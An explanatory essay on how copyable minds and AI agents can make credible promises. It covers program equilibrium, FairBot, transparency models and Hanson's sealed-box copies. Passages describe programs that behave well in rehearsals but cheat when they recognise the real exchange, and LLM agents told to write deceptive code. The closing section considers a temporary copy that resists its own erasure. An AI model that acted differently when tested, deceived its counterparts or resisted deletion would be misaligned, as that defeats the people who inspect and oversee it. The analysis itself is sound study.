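# How minds that can be copied can prove they will keep an agreement

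## What must be proved before one mind can rely on another's promise?

A promise is credible when the party receiving it has good reason to expect the other to keep it. People make their promises credible through indirect means such as contracts, deposits and reputations, because nobody can inspect a human mind to learn what it will do. A mind that runs on a computer can offer other evidence. Its owner can copy it, let the other party question the copy and rehearse the deal with it, and then erase the copy. Such minds include emulations of human brains, which remain hypothetical, and software agents built on neural networks, which are already in use. What this evidence proves about a promise is a question for game theory, cryptography and the philosophy of rational choice.

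### A deal that each side gains by breaking

Suppose that two agents each hold half of a set of measurements and agree to exchange halves, once, sending their files at the same moment. The other's half is worth 3 to each of them. Handing over one's own half costs 1, because the sender is then no longer its only holder. Each agent can keep the agreement by sending the real file, or break it by sending a worthless file of the same size. The payoffs to either agent are these:

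| | The other sends the real file | The other sends a worthless file |
|---|---|---|
| **Send the real file (cooperate)** | 2 | −1 |
| **Send a worthless file (defect)** | 3 | 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) defines the game by the order of an agent's payoffs, from best to worst: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Here those payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Whatever the other agent does, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating. So two agents who care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 0, although both would have preferred the exchange.

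A bare promise gives the other side no reason to cooperate, even if the other side believes it. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 2*q* − (1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 1, on average, and defecting is worth 3*q*. A convincing promise raises *q*, which makes both choices worth more, but defecting is still worth 1 more than cooperating. The promise is also poor evidence of what the agent making it will do. If the promise persuades the other side to cooperate, an agent that means to cheat gets 3 and an honest agent gets only 2, so the cheat has at least as much reason to make it.

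Taking turns does not remove the difficulty. The encyclopedia quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would profit from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens later refuses to help first because he expects his neighbour not to return the favour. Each then works alone, and both lose their harvests. In the exchange of files, if the second agent receives the real file, it gets 2 for answering honestly and 3 for cheating. The first agent foresees this and sends nothing of value.

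People cooperate more than this argument predicts. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people played the game with an AI partner, found that one exchange of messages before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and that chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. But its subjects played repeatedly, with no fixed last round, so breaking a promise could lose them their partner's cooperation later. The mathematician John Nash made much the same point in the early 1950s about the first experiment on the game, in which two people played it a hundred times. He argued that their failure to defect every time did not show that defection would be irrational in a single round. Cooperation is harder to secure in a single round, which is the natural case for a copy that will not exist tomorrow.

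### Two meanings of commitment

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes how an agent can change what the other side has reason to expect by making a commitment, which is in essence a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice." In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000, and shows the seller the bet. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he has a real reason to refuse. The bet changes what the seller expects only if the seller can see it.

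The same device can make cooperation worthwhile in the exchange of files. Suppose that each agent deposits 2 with a reliable third party and loses the deposit if it sends a worthless file. If the other agent cooperates, defecting now yields 3 − 2 = 1 and cooperating yields 2. If the other defects, defecting yields 0 − 2 = −2 and cooperating yields −1. Any deposit larger than 1 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other does. Both agents have to be bound, however. If only one has visibly and unconditionally committed to cooperate, the other still prefers 3 to 2, so it defects and the committed agent gets −1. An agent that moves second can more safely commit to cooperate if and only if the other has cooperated.

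Schelling treated the promise as a special kind of commitment, one made to the other party in a bargain and needed whenever the agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. He observed that a corporation benefits from the right to be sued because nobody would otherwise lend to it or sign a contract with it. But some promises have no such backing. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner may gladly swear silence, but they may find no way to make the oath binding. In other cases, one party cannot tell whether the other has complied. Someone who buys a vote in a secret election cannot check how the voter voted, and may have to pay according to who wins.

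Software agents can use some of the ordinary devices for securing promises. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting them to escrow payments (a third party holds the money until both sides have performed), legal contracts and assurance contracts, in which a pledge binds only if enough others pledge too. These work when someone can detect a breach and the agent, or whoever is responsible for it, has something to lose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that a deployer can run agents at a distance and create or destroy them easily, which gives others little reason to trust them. A fine has no effect on an agent that no longer exists. Where neither deposits nor courts can secure a promise, the other party has to look for evidence in the mind itself. Such proof would also carry a risk, since an agent that can prove it will keep a promise may also be able to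 prove it will carry out a threat. The same report gives the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

Cryptographers use "commitment" in a much narrower sense, for a procedure in which a sender fixes a value while keeping it hidden and reveals it later. A common method is to combine the value with a long random number, put both through a function that nobody knows how to reverse, and publish the short result. When the sender later discloses the value and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the results match. The sender cannot swap in a different value after publishing the result. This is useful for sealed bids, where no bidder should be able to adjust an offer after seeing the others.

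An agent in the exchange of files could commit in this way to the word "cooperate", send a worthless file, and then open the commitment correctly. The other agent would still get −1, because a cryptographic commitment only proves what somebody wrote down earlier. It becomes a commitment in Schelling's sense, which changes what somebody will do, only if some mechanism carries out the hidden value. For example, a program could hold both real files and release them according to the moves the agents fixed in advance.

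A digital signature is similarly limited. The signer uses a secret key to compute a tag for a particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key produced the tag and that nobody has altered the message since. The signature does not show that the message is true or that the signer will act on it.

### Minds that can be copied and still not understood

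In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes in detail what an economy of emulated minds might look like. An emulation, or "em", is a computing device that closely mimics the signals in one particular human brain, and so has that person's memories and mental habits. The book imagines a hypothetical future, perhaps within a century, in which emulations have become cheap. Copying an em onto blank hardware creates a second mind that is identical to the first until their experiences diverge.

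Most ems in this scenario are temporary. Hanson uses the word "spur" for a copy that is made for one short task and then ended or retired. Many spur tasks take about an hour as the copy experiences it, and in his account ems regard the end of a spur less as a death than as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. The original is the mind that was copied and that carries on afterwards. A spur could enter a negotiation, learn secrets and then be erased along with them. This use of copies depends heavily on what the spur can prove about the original.

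The same things are physically possible with software agents built on neural networks. A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network performs well. Anyone who has the weights and the surrounding program can copy the agent, run it many times on different inputs and delete it.

A very small program is easy to check. A reader can fully understand a three-line program that cooperates when it has received a real file and defects otherwise. A trained network or a scanned brain is harder to check, even when it is stored as a file, because it contains no line about keeping promises. Hanson assumes that people will copy brains well before they understand them, so nobody will be able to usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. His ems are opaque, meaning that nobody can work out how they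 will behave in future, even by reading every bit of their structure.

A counterpart that can run an opaque network and fix any random choices can see exactly what the network does with a particular message. But it has no way to get from such cases, or from the weights, to a statement about every message the agent might receive. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Better methods for interpreting networks would reduce this opacity. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes agents' code as something that other agents can read or understand "in theory", and says that this kind of mutual transparency has yet to find practical applications.

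### Three claims inside one promise

A counterpart that examines a mind and decides to trust it relies on three claims: that what the mind says is true, that the mind is disposed to do what it has agreed to do, and that the mind examined is the one that will act. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. Suppose an agent promises to send its file in return for the counterpart's, and the counterpart examines the agent and then sends its own file first.

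An agent can be the one its counterpart examined, and do exactly what it promised, yet still have told the counterpart something false. If it says that its measurements are sound and sends the promised file, but the measurements came from a broken instrument, the counterpart has given away something valuable for nothing. This is so whether the agent lied or was mistaken, though the difference may matter a good deal for detecting the problem. Schelling noted that outsiders can often prove facts of this sort, as when a doctor vouches for someone's health or an auditor for a firm's accounts.

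Suppose the measurements are sound, and the agent truthfully says so and says that it intends to send them. Then the counterpart's file arrives, and the agent reconsiders, sees that keeping its own half is worth 1 more, and sends nothing of value. The agent lacked a disposition to comply that would survive the moment when breaking the agreement pays. Philosophers who study "transparent" players, whose intentions others can see completely, face the same problem of why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention if there is benefit in ignoring it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Of the three claims, opacity weakens the one about disposition most, because it concerns a situation that has not yet arisen, and a mind may behave well in every rehearsal but badly when some particular condition is met.

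In the remaining case, the counterpart examines an agent that is truthful and would certainly have complied, but the agent's owner then deploys a different version. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists changes to code after inspection among the weaknesses of commitments that rely on showing one's code, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that those who deploy agents may claim to run one kind while using another. With emulations, the problem can arise without fraud. If the counterpart has examined a spur, the original is a separate mind by the time it has to perform, and it may have since learned something that changes its view of the deal. Hanson supposes that ems can usually verify whom they are dealing with and will want reliable records of their copying, but an accurate record of which copy came from which does not show whether two copies would still make the same choice.

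The counterpart can rely on the promise without being certain of any of the three claims. Let *p* be the probability that all three hold, and suppose that the counterpart gets −1 if any of them fails. Sending the real file first is then worth 3*p* − 1 on average, against 0 for sending a worthless one and getting the same in return, so the counterpart should send the real file if *p* is above one third. If the three claims are independent, 70% confidence in each gives a *p* of about 34%, which is barely enough. If the counterpart stood to lose 10 instead of 1 by cooperating alone, *p* would have to exceed 83%, which would require about 94% confidence in each claim.

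## How much of a mind must be visible for its promise to count?

An agent's confidence in another agent's promise must come from what it can see of that agent. The most favourable case is full visibility, in which each agent is a program that receives the complete text of the other before it acts. Both are assumed to know that the text shown is the program that will run, so the only remaining question is what that program is disposed to do.

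### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed this setting in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. A computer gives each program the text of the other and runs both, and their outputs are the moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players submit the same program, one that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. The program only has to compare two files, not analyze what either one does. In the exchange of measurements, two such programs send each other the real files and get 2 each. If a player submits anything else, even a text that differs by one character, the other program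 defects and that player gets 0 at most. A player can't get the payoff of 3 for cheating, because any change that would make the program cheat also means it is no longer an exact copy.

The same method supports many other agreements. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) summarises Tennenholtz's result. Programs can sustain any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by each choosing moves at random with fixed probabilities, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the exchange of files, that guaranteed payoff is 0. So in one agreement, the first agent always sends the real file and the second sends its own half the time, which gives them 0.5 and 2.5 on average. The first agent cannot do better by submitting another program, because it would then get at most 0. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.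 Visible code therefore makes an agreement reliable, but it does not ensure that the agreement is fair or determine which agreement the players reach.

Exact copying is also a fragile basis for cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that if two programmers write Tennenholtz's program slightly differently, the two versions defect against each other. A programmer can add a list of other acceptable texts, but somebody has to decide in advance which programs belong on it. Minds that learn would fail the comparison almost at once, because a spur that has lived for an hour no longer matches its original, and one more step of training changes a network's weights.

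A program could instead run the other program and copy what it does. If both do this, each simulation contains another and neither program finishes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, proposes that each program act without simulating in a small fraction of cases. Suppose each cooperates outright one time in a hundred and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends in cooperation after about a hundred steps on average, and every program further up the chain copies it. Against a program that always defects, this one cooperates only one time in a hundred and loses 0.01 on average.

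In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and prefer simulation because it treats any two programs the same if they behave the same. Simulation could also work on an opaque mind, since it requires only running the mind, not understanding it. But a simulation is good evidence only if the mind behaves in it as it would in the real exchange.

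### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can express statements about programs and proofs if both are coded as numbers. As long as the axioms prove only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

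Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is hard to guess, because each needs a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to require a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on without end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. After about five minutes of discussion, some 95% expected the search for a proof to fail and the program to defect.

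The notation □S means "S has a proof". By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove □S → S ("if S has a proof, then S is true"), they also prove S. So they can prove □S → S only for statements they can already prove. This is surprising because □S → S looks like something the axioms should be able to prove for every statement, true or false.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation as follows:

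1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first will. This follows directly from its code, so the axioms prove □A → B. In the same way, they prove □B → A.
2. Therefore, if A and B both have proofs, A and B are both true.
3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B. Combined with step 2, this gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".
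5. So each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

The two programs can have different source code, since the argument uses only the rule by which each one acts. They can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, can even use different axioms.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues outline the proof for this case. Let C stand for mutual cooperation, and let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then C". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so there is also a proof that Ψ has a proof. Together, these two proofs give a proof of C, which causes both programs to cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, then C. This statement is Ψ, so the reasoning above proves Ψ. Ψ therefore has a proof, and C follows.

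Two FairBots do not end up defecting in the same way, because nothing in their code makes them defect when they find a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues also examine the mirror image of FairBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other when they can search through long enough proofs, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, because proving that the other will defect makes each of them defect. When FairBot meets its mirror image, FairBot defects and the other cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) for a proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. This symmetry means the two programs must make opposite moves, and since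 no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot must be the one that defects.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which requires a second proof, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. The second proof requires an additional axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot would defect means proving that FairBot's search for a proof would fail, and Peano arithmetic alone cannot prove that a statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic.

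A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length. Two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough and defect otherwise. Levine lists how high it must be as an open problem in the field. Trying every possible proof in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length, but Critch and colleagues note that the theorem holds whatever the search order. If each program tries the right proof first, both finish in a fraction of a second. So two agents could agree on a proof beforehand and then only have to check it.

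The agreement does not have to be certain either. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that cooperates with a set probability if it can prove that the other player cooperates with at least that probability. When the probability is set at 95%, two copies both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

The greater obstacle is that FairBot cooperates only when it can prove that the other program will cooperate. It may therefore defect against a program that is certain to cooperate, because that program's code is too tangled for the search to find a proof. An opaque mind has the same problem even when its counterpart holds a complete copy of it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that giving one neural network's weights to another as input is impractical because there are too many of them, they have no structure that the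 other network could interpret, and different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

### Judging a disposition with some errors

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asks how visible people's dispositions have to be for their promises to count. He compares straightforward maximisers, who do whatever benefits them most at each moment, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return. He assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

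In the exchange of files, these judgements must be right more than 60% of the time for conditional cooperators to do better than a defector among them. Let *q* be the probability that an agent correctly judges whether the other is a conditional cooperator or a defector. Two conditional cooperators both get 2 if they recognise each other and 0 if neither recognises the other. If only one does, it sends the real file and gets −1 while the other gets 3. When the two judgements are independent, a conditional cooperator's average payoff is 2*q*. A defector among conditional cooperators gets 3 when the other mistakes it for a cooperator and 0 otherwise, so its average is 3(1 − *q*). The two averages are equal at *q* = 0.6. If judgements are right 80% of the time, a conditional cooperator averages 1.6 and a defector 0.6.

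This assumes that everyone else is a conditional cooperator. If only half of them are, a conditional cooperator also loses 1 whenever it mistakes a defector for another conditional cooperator, and *q* has to exceed about 0.67 for its disposition to be advantageous. If one in ten are, *q* has to exceed about 0.86. So the first few cooperators in a population of defectors need to be much better judges than those who come later.

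Gauthier argues, in MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, that acquiring the cooperative disposition is rational because it does best in dealings with similar agents, and that once an agent has the disposition, acting on it is rational too. Many critics have doubted that a rational agent could constrain its own later choices in this way, and *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) adds that Gauthier never specified a mechanism for this. Program equilibrium supplies one for simple programs, because a player who has submitted FairBot has no later choice to make. But an emulation or a trained network may keep deliberating while it runs, so its counterpart still has to judge how that deliberation will end.

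The example also treats *q* as fixed, although a defector benefits from looking like a cooperator. Suppose that agents recognise a true conditional cooperator with probability *a* and mistake a defector for one with probability *b*. A cooperator among other cooperators then gets 2*a*, and a defector among them gets 3*b*, so cooperating is better only if *b* is less than two thirds of *a*. If defectors learn to imitate cooperators perfectly, *b* equals *a*, and a defector always gets more than a cooperator, however readily cooperators recognise one another.

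### When a cheat looks the same as an honest agent

Duclaux and colleagues give a general model of what programs can learn about each other. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief is a list of the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A transparency map determines which belief a program receives for each program the opponent could submit. Under full transparency, the belief gives the opponent's actual program a probability of 1. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits. In between, the belief may reflect what someone could learn by questioning the opponent or by knowing which family of AI models it belongs to. An equilibrium is again a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one.

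The model makes precise what it means for cheating to be invisible. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other side and does something else. More exactly, take any program π that the player might submit, any belief μ that it might receive about its opponent, and any move *x*. There must then be a program ρ that satisfies two conditions:

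- the opponent receives the same belief about ρ as it would about π;
- ρ makes the move *x* when it receives μ.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria (those in which no player chooses at random) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection, the same outcome as if neither program could see anything of the other.

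To prove this, suppose that two programs are in equilibrium and both cooperate. The first player could replace its program with one that looks the same to the second player's program but defects when given the belief it actually receives. The second player's program gets the same input as before, so it still cooperates. The first player now gets 3 instead of 2, so the original pair was not in equilibrium. The same argument rules out every outcome in which either player could do better by changing only its own move. Conversely, if two moves are in equilibrium in the original game, programs that always make those moves are in equilibrium too, whatever they can see.

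The substitution argument also applies when only one player can deviate undetected. That player's move in any pure equilibrium must still be its best reply, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. The other player then defects too, since cooperating would give it −1. An agent fully open to inspection therefore gains nothing in this game by dealing with one that can still hide a change of behaviour.

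If a counterpart knows a program only by its answers to a set of test inputs, a player can submit a program that gives the same answers and behaves differently everywhere else. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters cheating only if the program cannot distinguish real inputs from test inputs. Suppose a counterpart rehearses the exchange a thousand times with worthless files. A program that can recognise a real file may send its own file in every rehearsal but have a hidden disposition to cheat, triggered by the real file. More rehearsals of the same kind would not reveal this disposition, but making the rehearsals indistinguishable from the real exchange could.

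The theorem states a condition under which what programs see is of no use to them. It does not imply that they will cooperate whenever cheating is detectable. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether an agreement that holds at one level of transparency must also hold at a higher one. More information helps a program detect cheating, but it also changes the inputs the program acts on.

### Eight programs with more or less information

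To study cases between these extremes, Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria among eight programs, using the payoffs from the exchange of files. The programs included FairBot with a limit on proof length, its mirror image, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Running the proof searches would have taken too long, so the researchers established the outcome of each pairing by mathematical proof and checked it by computer. Two outcomes depended on an unsolved problem about how long some proofs have to be, so they repeated the analysis with both possible answers.

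Under full transparency, the 21 basic equilibria (the ones from which all the others can be formed by mixing) fell into three groups. Both players always cooperated in the first group and always defected in the third. The second group was a single equilibrium in which the players chose their programs at random, both cooperated 11 times in 18, and each got 1.5 on average. Only FairBot appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chose it there with a probability of at least one ninth.

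They also simulated populations in which programs met at random and became more common if they earned more than average. All of the populations they sampled ended in full cooperation, although about 4% did not when they assumed the other answer to the unsolved problem. FairBot usually shared the final population with programs that cooperate more readily, including unconditional cooperators, which did as well as FairBot as long as no defectors were left. Defectors could easily have invaded a population of only unconditional cooperators, but none of the eight programs could earn more against a population of FairBots than FairBot itself did.

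To test partial transparency, each program was given probabilities for which opponent it faced instead of the opponent's text. It added up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperated if the total reached a threshold called its caution. FairBot loses its guarantee under this rule, because the actual opponent may be one it would not have cooperated with. Transparency was measured as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes, from 0 to 1. Beliefs were based on how similarly two programs behave in one set of trials, and on how similar their code is in another.

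Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for beliefs based on behaviour and 0.07 for beliefs based on code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the other answer to the unsolved problem, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

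These thresholds apply only to this set of eight programs and are not estimates for real agents. A transparency of 0.48 is also a different quantity from an accuracy of 0.6 in Gauthier's example. More importantly, a player who wanted to cheat could choose only from the same eight programs, and none of them was designed to resemble FairBot and then defect. Someone who can write a new program to do that is a harder opponent, and the more freely they can write it, the closer the situation is to the one in the theorem.

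### Language models that read and write programs

FairBot needs a proof, but an agent could also read the other's code and form an opinion, as a human programmer would. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models do this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They asked models whether each of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes about programs that act partly at random.

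If an agent could judge its counterpart's disposition with 88% accuracy, conditional cooperation would yield 1.76 in Gauthier's example, compared with 0.36 for defecting. But the models had an easier task, because they predicted behaviour towards one fixed, harmless opponent and nobody had written the programs to deceive a reader. An agent deciding whether to trust a promise needs to judge code accurately even when the code's author is trying to mislead it.

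In a second experiment, language models wrote the programs themselves. Two agents, both based on the model Kimi K2, each submitted a program that could read the other's code, and the programs played a ten-round game. The agents then saw each other's programs and the results and wrote new programs, ten times in all. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The game was either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or one about collecting coins on a grid, in which taking the other player's coins makes that player lose points.

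The agents instructed to deceive attempted exploitation most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead a reader, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The agents that avoided deception lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds, partly because they often wrote defences against tricks they had seen in earlier programs.

The programs relied most on the opponent's code in the first round of submissions, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon found that simple programs that returned cooperation for cooperation did nearly as well as anything else, so they dropped the parts that analysed code. Most of the cooperation in this experiment therefore probably came from repetition, which makes the result weaker evidence about agreements that two agents make only once.

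Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kinds of agent would spread if more successful agents became more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from any starting mixture. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the agents that avoided deception or the deceptive ones, depending on where it began, so being able to read each other's code was not enough to drive out the deceivers.

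In both this experiment and the work of Lin and colleagues, an opaque model writes a readable program. The counterpart can read the program without having to interpret the model's weights. It learns only how the program is disposed to act, so the promise is only as reliable as the program's control over the file. If the model can still withhold the file or replace the program after the inspection, the counterpart must judge the model itself.

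## What can a temporary copy prove that its original cannot?

An agent whose mind nobody can read could still explain to a counterpart why a deal benefits them both, or show its measurements to prove that they are sound. But this information may be worth more than the deal, and the counterpart cannot unlearn it. If the counterpart runs on a computer, a temporary copy of it can hear the secret, reach a conclusion and then be deleted, so that only the conclusion remains.

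### Hanson's one-bit box

Robin Hanson proposes such an arrangement in *Bits Of Secrets*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. His example is someone who wants to persuade an associate not to go to a party, because one of the associate's former partners will be there. Giving the reason would also reveal that this person is in town and is friendly with the host. Saying "trust me" works only if the associate already does. If both were emulations, they could proceed as follows:

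1. The speaker offers to explain in private, and the associate, who is the counterpart here, asks for proof.
2. Whoever runs the box copies both minds and puts the two copies together in an isolated computation, perhaps with access to public records or other sources.
3. The speaker's copy explains its reasons to the counterpart's copy.
4. The counterpart's copy chooses "yes" or "no".
5. The operator erases the whole box, and the two originals learn only the answer.

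The temporary copies are spurs, and the computation is a sealed box. Minds or programs enter it with their secrets, and only an agreed output leaves. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls this box a "safe" and sums up its message as "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know."

Hanson suggests that a colleague could prove a compromise is politically sound without revealing who supports or opposes it, and that a suspect could let investigators look through private stores to show that they contain no stolen goods. In Hanson's book, temporary copies of police, called spurs, study private information and report only the legal violations they find, and rulers use safes to reassure wary citizens.

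In the exchange of measurements, the counterpart's spur could run whatever tests it liked on the agent's half of the data and answer "yes" if the data were sound. The counterpart would then know that the file was worth having before receiving it. A human buyer of secret information, such as an unpatented invention, usually has to choose between seeing it first and paying for it unseen. The agent could still send a different file afterwards. To make a switch detectable, it could publish a cryptographic commitment to the file beforehand, and the spur could check that the file it tested matches the commitment.

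### The roach motel protocol

A more elaborate design, the "roach motel protocol", was suggested to players of *Eclipse Phase*, a science-fiction role-playing game whose characters can copy their minds. Arenamontanus described it in *When trust is not enough*, a post on the game's forum, and apparently named it after the cockroach trap. Arenamontanus is almost certainly Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist whose subjects include whole brain emulation, according to the EA Forum's *Anders Sandberg*. Sandberg uses Arenamontanus as his Bluesky handle, and an entry by Sandberg (2001) for the fictional world Orion's Arm describes a sage of the same name. The publisher of *Eclipse Phase* also asked him to review the game.

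In the post's example, several parties hire an arbitration firm and agree with it on what kind of result may come out, such as the highest bidder and the size of the bid for an auction, or the text of the contract for a contract negotiation. Each party then sends a copy of itself into a small offline computer. The copies negotiate at high speed, in any way they like, in the presence of an AI that represents the firm. When they reach an agreement or give up for good, the AI writes the result to a separate section of memory, and the computer destroys everything else. A staff member removes the piece of memory that holds the result and ceremonially throws the rest into a fireplace. The originals can then sign what their copies agreed to.

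This is fiction, and the post contains no security analysis. Its claim that no knowledge can escape is too strong, because the text of a contract may reveal much about the negotiation. But the design goes further than Hanson's. Both sides can bring secrets, such as an idea for a show and the most a buyer would pay for it. They also agree on the form of the result before anyone hears a secret, so nobody can propose a form that makes it easier to smuggle one out. The design doesn't depend on a human brain, so software agents could use it too.

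### Why an original might believe its copy

Because a spur, or temporary copy, starts with its original's values and judgement, a reason that convinces the spur an hour later would probably have convinced the original too. The opinion of a human adviser who hears a secret on someone's behalf is weaker evidence, because the adviser may want something different or weigh the facts differently. Hanson expects ems to trust other copies of the same person more than people today trust their families or identical twins.

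However, a spur judges no better than its original. Suppose the counterpart thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker's reason is sound. Suppose also that its spur would say "yes" to 90% of sound reasons and 20% of unsound ones. After a "yes", the probability that the reason is sound is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If the speaker is persuasive enough to get a "yes" for 60% of unsound reasons, the probability is only 60%. If it can get a "yes" for 90% of them, the probability stays at 50%, and the counterpart learns nothing from the answer.

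The listener may be easier to mislead inside the box. Outside it, someone who hears a doubtful argument can take time to think, ask a friend, or discover months later that it was false and warn others. The spur has to decide before the box closes, and the erasure that protects the secret also destroys the record of any lie. A reader commenting on the Overcoming Bias post suggests that the listener would rely mainly on information it could verify in other sources inside the box. In the party example, the spur might look up the guest list. A claim that rests only on the speaker's memory would be much harder to verify.

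The spur also has a reason to answer falsely. Suppose it is asked whether a compromise has enough political support, and it learns that the compromise does, but that its original would lose her job because of it. The spur can warn her only by saying "no", which is false and would mislead anyone else who relied on the answer. The parties can reduce this problem by asking what the original would want to do ("Would I support this compromise?") instead of about a fact.

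### Threats inside the box

Because a spur cares about its original, the speaker can pressure it by threatening the original. Hanson describes a speaker who has committed in some way to hurting the original unless the box returns the desired answer. The speaker's copy reveals this only inside the box. Suppose the original would lose 1 by acting on a false "yes" and 5 from the punishment. The spur says "yes" to save its original 4, whatever it thinks of the speaker's reasons. The original cannot distinguish this "yes" from an honest one. If originals come to expect threats, they will also discount the answers that honest speakers obtain.

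Hanson's remedy is to add an independent judge who can make the box return "void" on suspecting a threat. The judge must be hard to hurt, or the speaker could threaten the judge in the same way as the counterpart. The judge cannot stop the punishment, since the speaker may have committed to punish any result except "yes". But if judges usually recognise threats, a speaker has little to gain by making them. The judge in the box must also be a copy that ends with the others, or it would carry their secrets out.

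A mistaken "void" would be awkward for an honest speaker, because it implies that the judge suspected a threat, and afterwards nobody remembers what the speaker's spur said. The judge also has to recognise more than open threats. In Arenamontanus's version, one copy might try to hack another, so the computer has protections against hacking, and the parties can set the computer to destroy itself if hacking happens.

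### A copy that does not want to end

A spur may stop wanting what its original wants, because it knows as soon as it wakes in the box that it will be erased after the negotiation while its original carries on. One commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post thought the spur would see its original as bent on destroying whatever was unique to the spur, and would develop hopes that conflicted with the original's. Other commenters compared the erasure to losing two hours of memory, which is close to how Hanson expects ems to see it.

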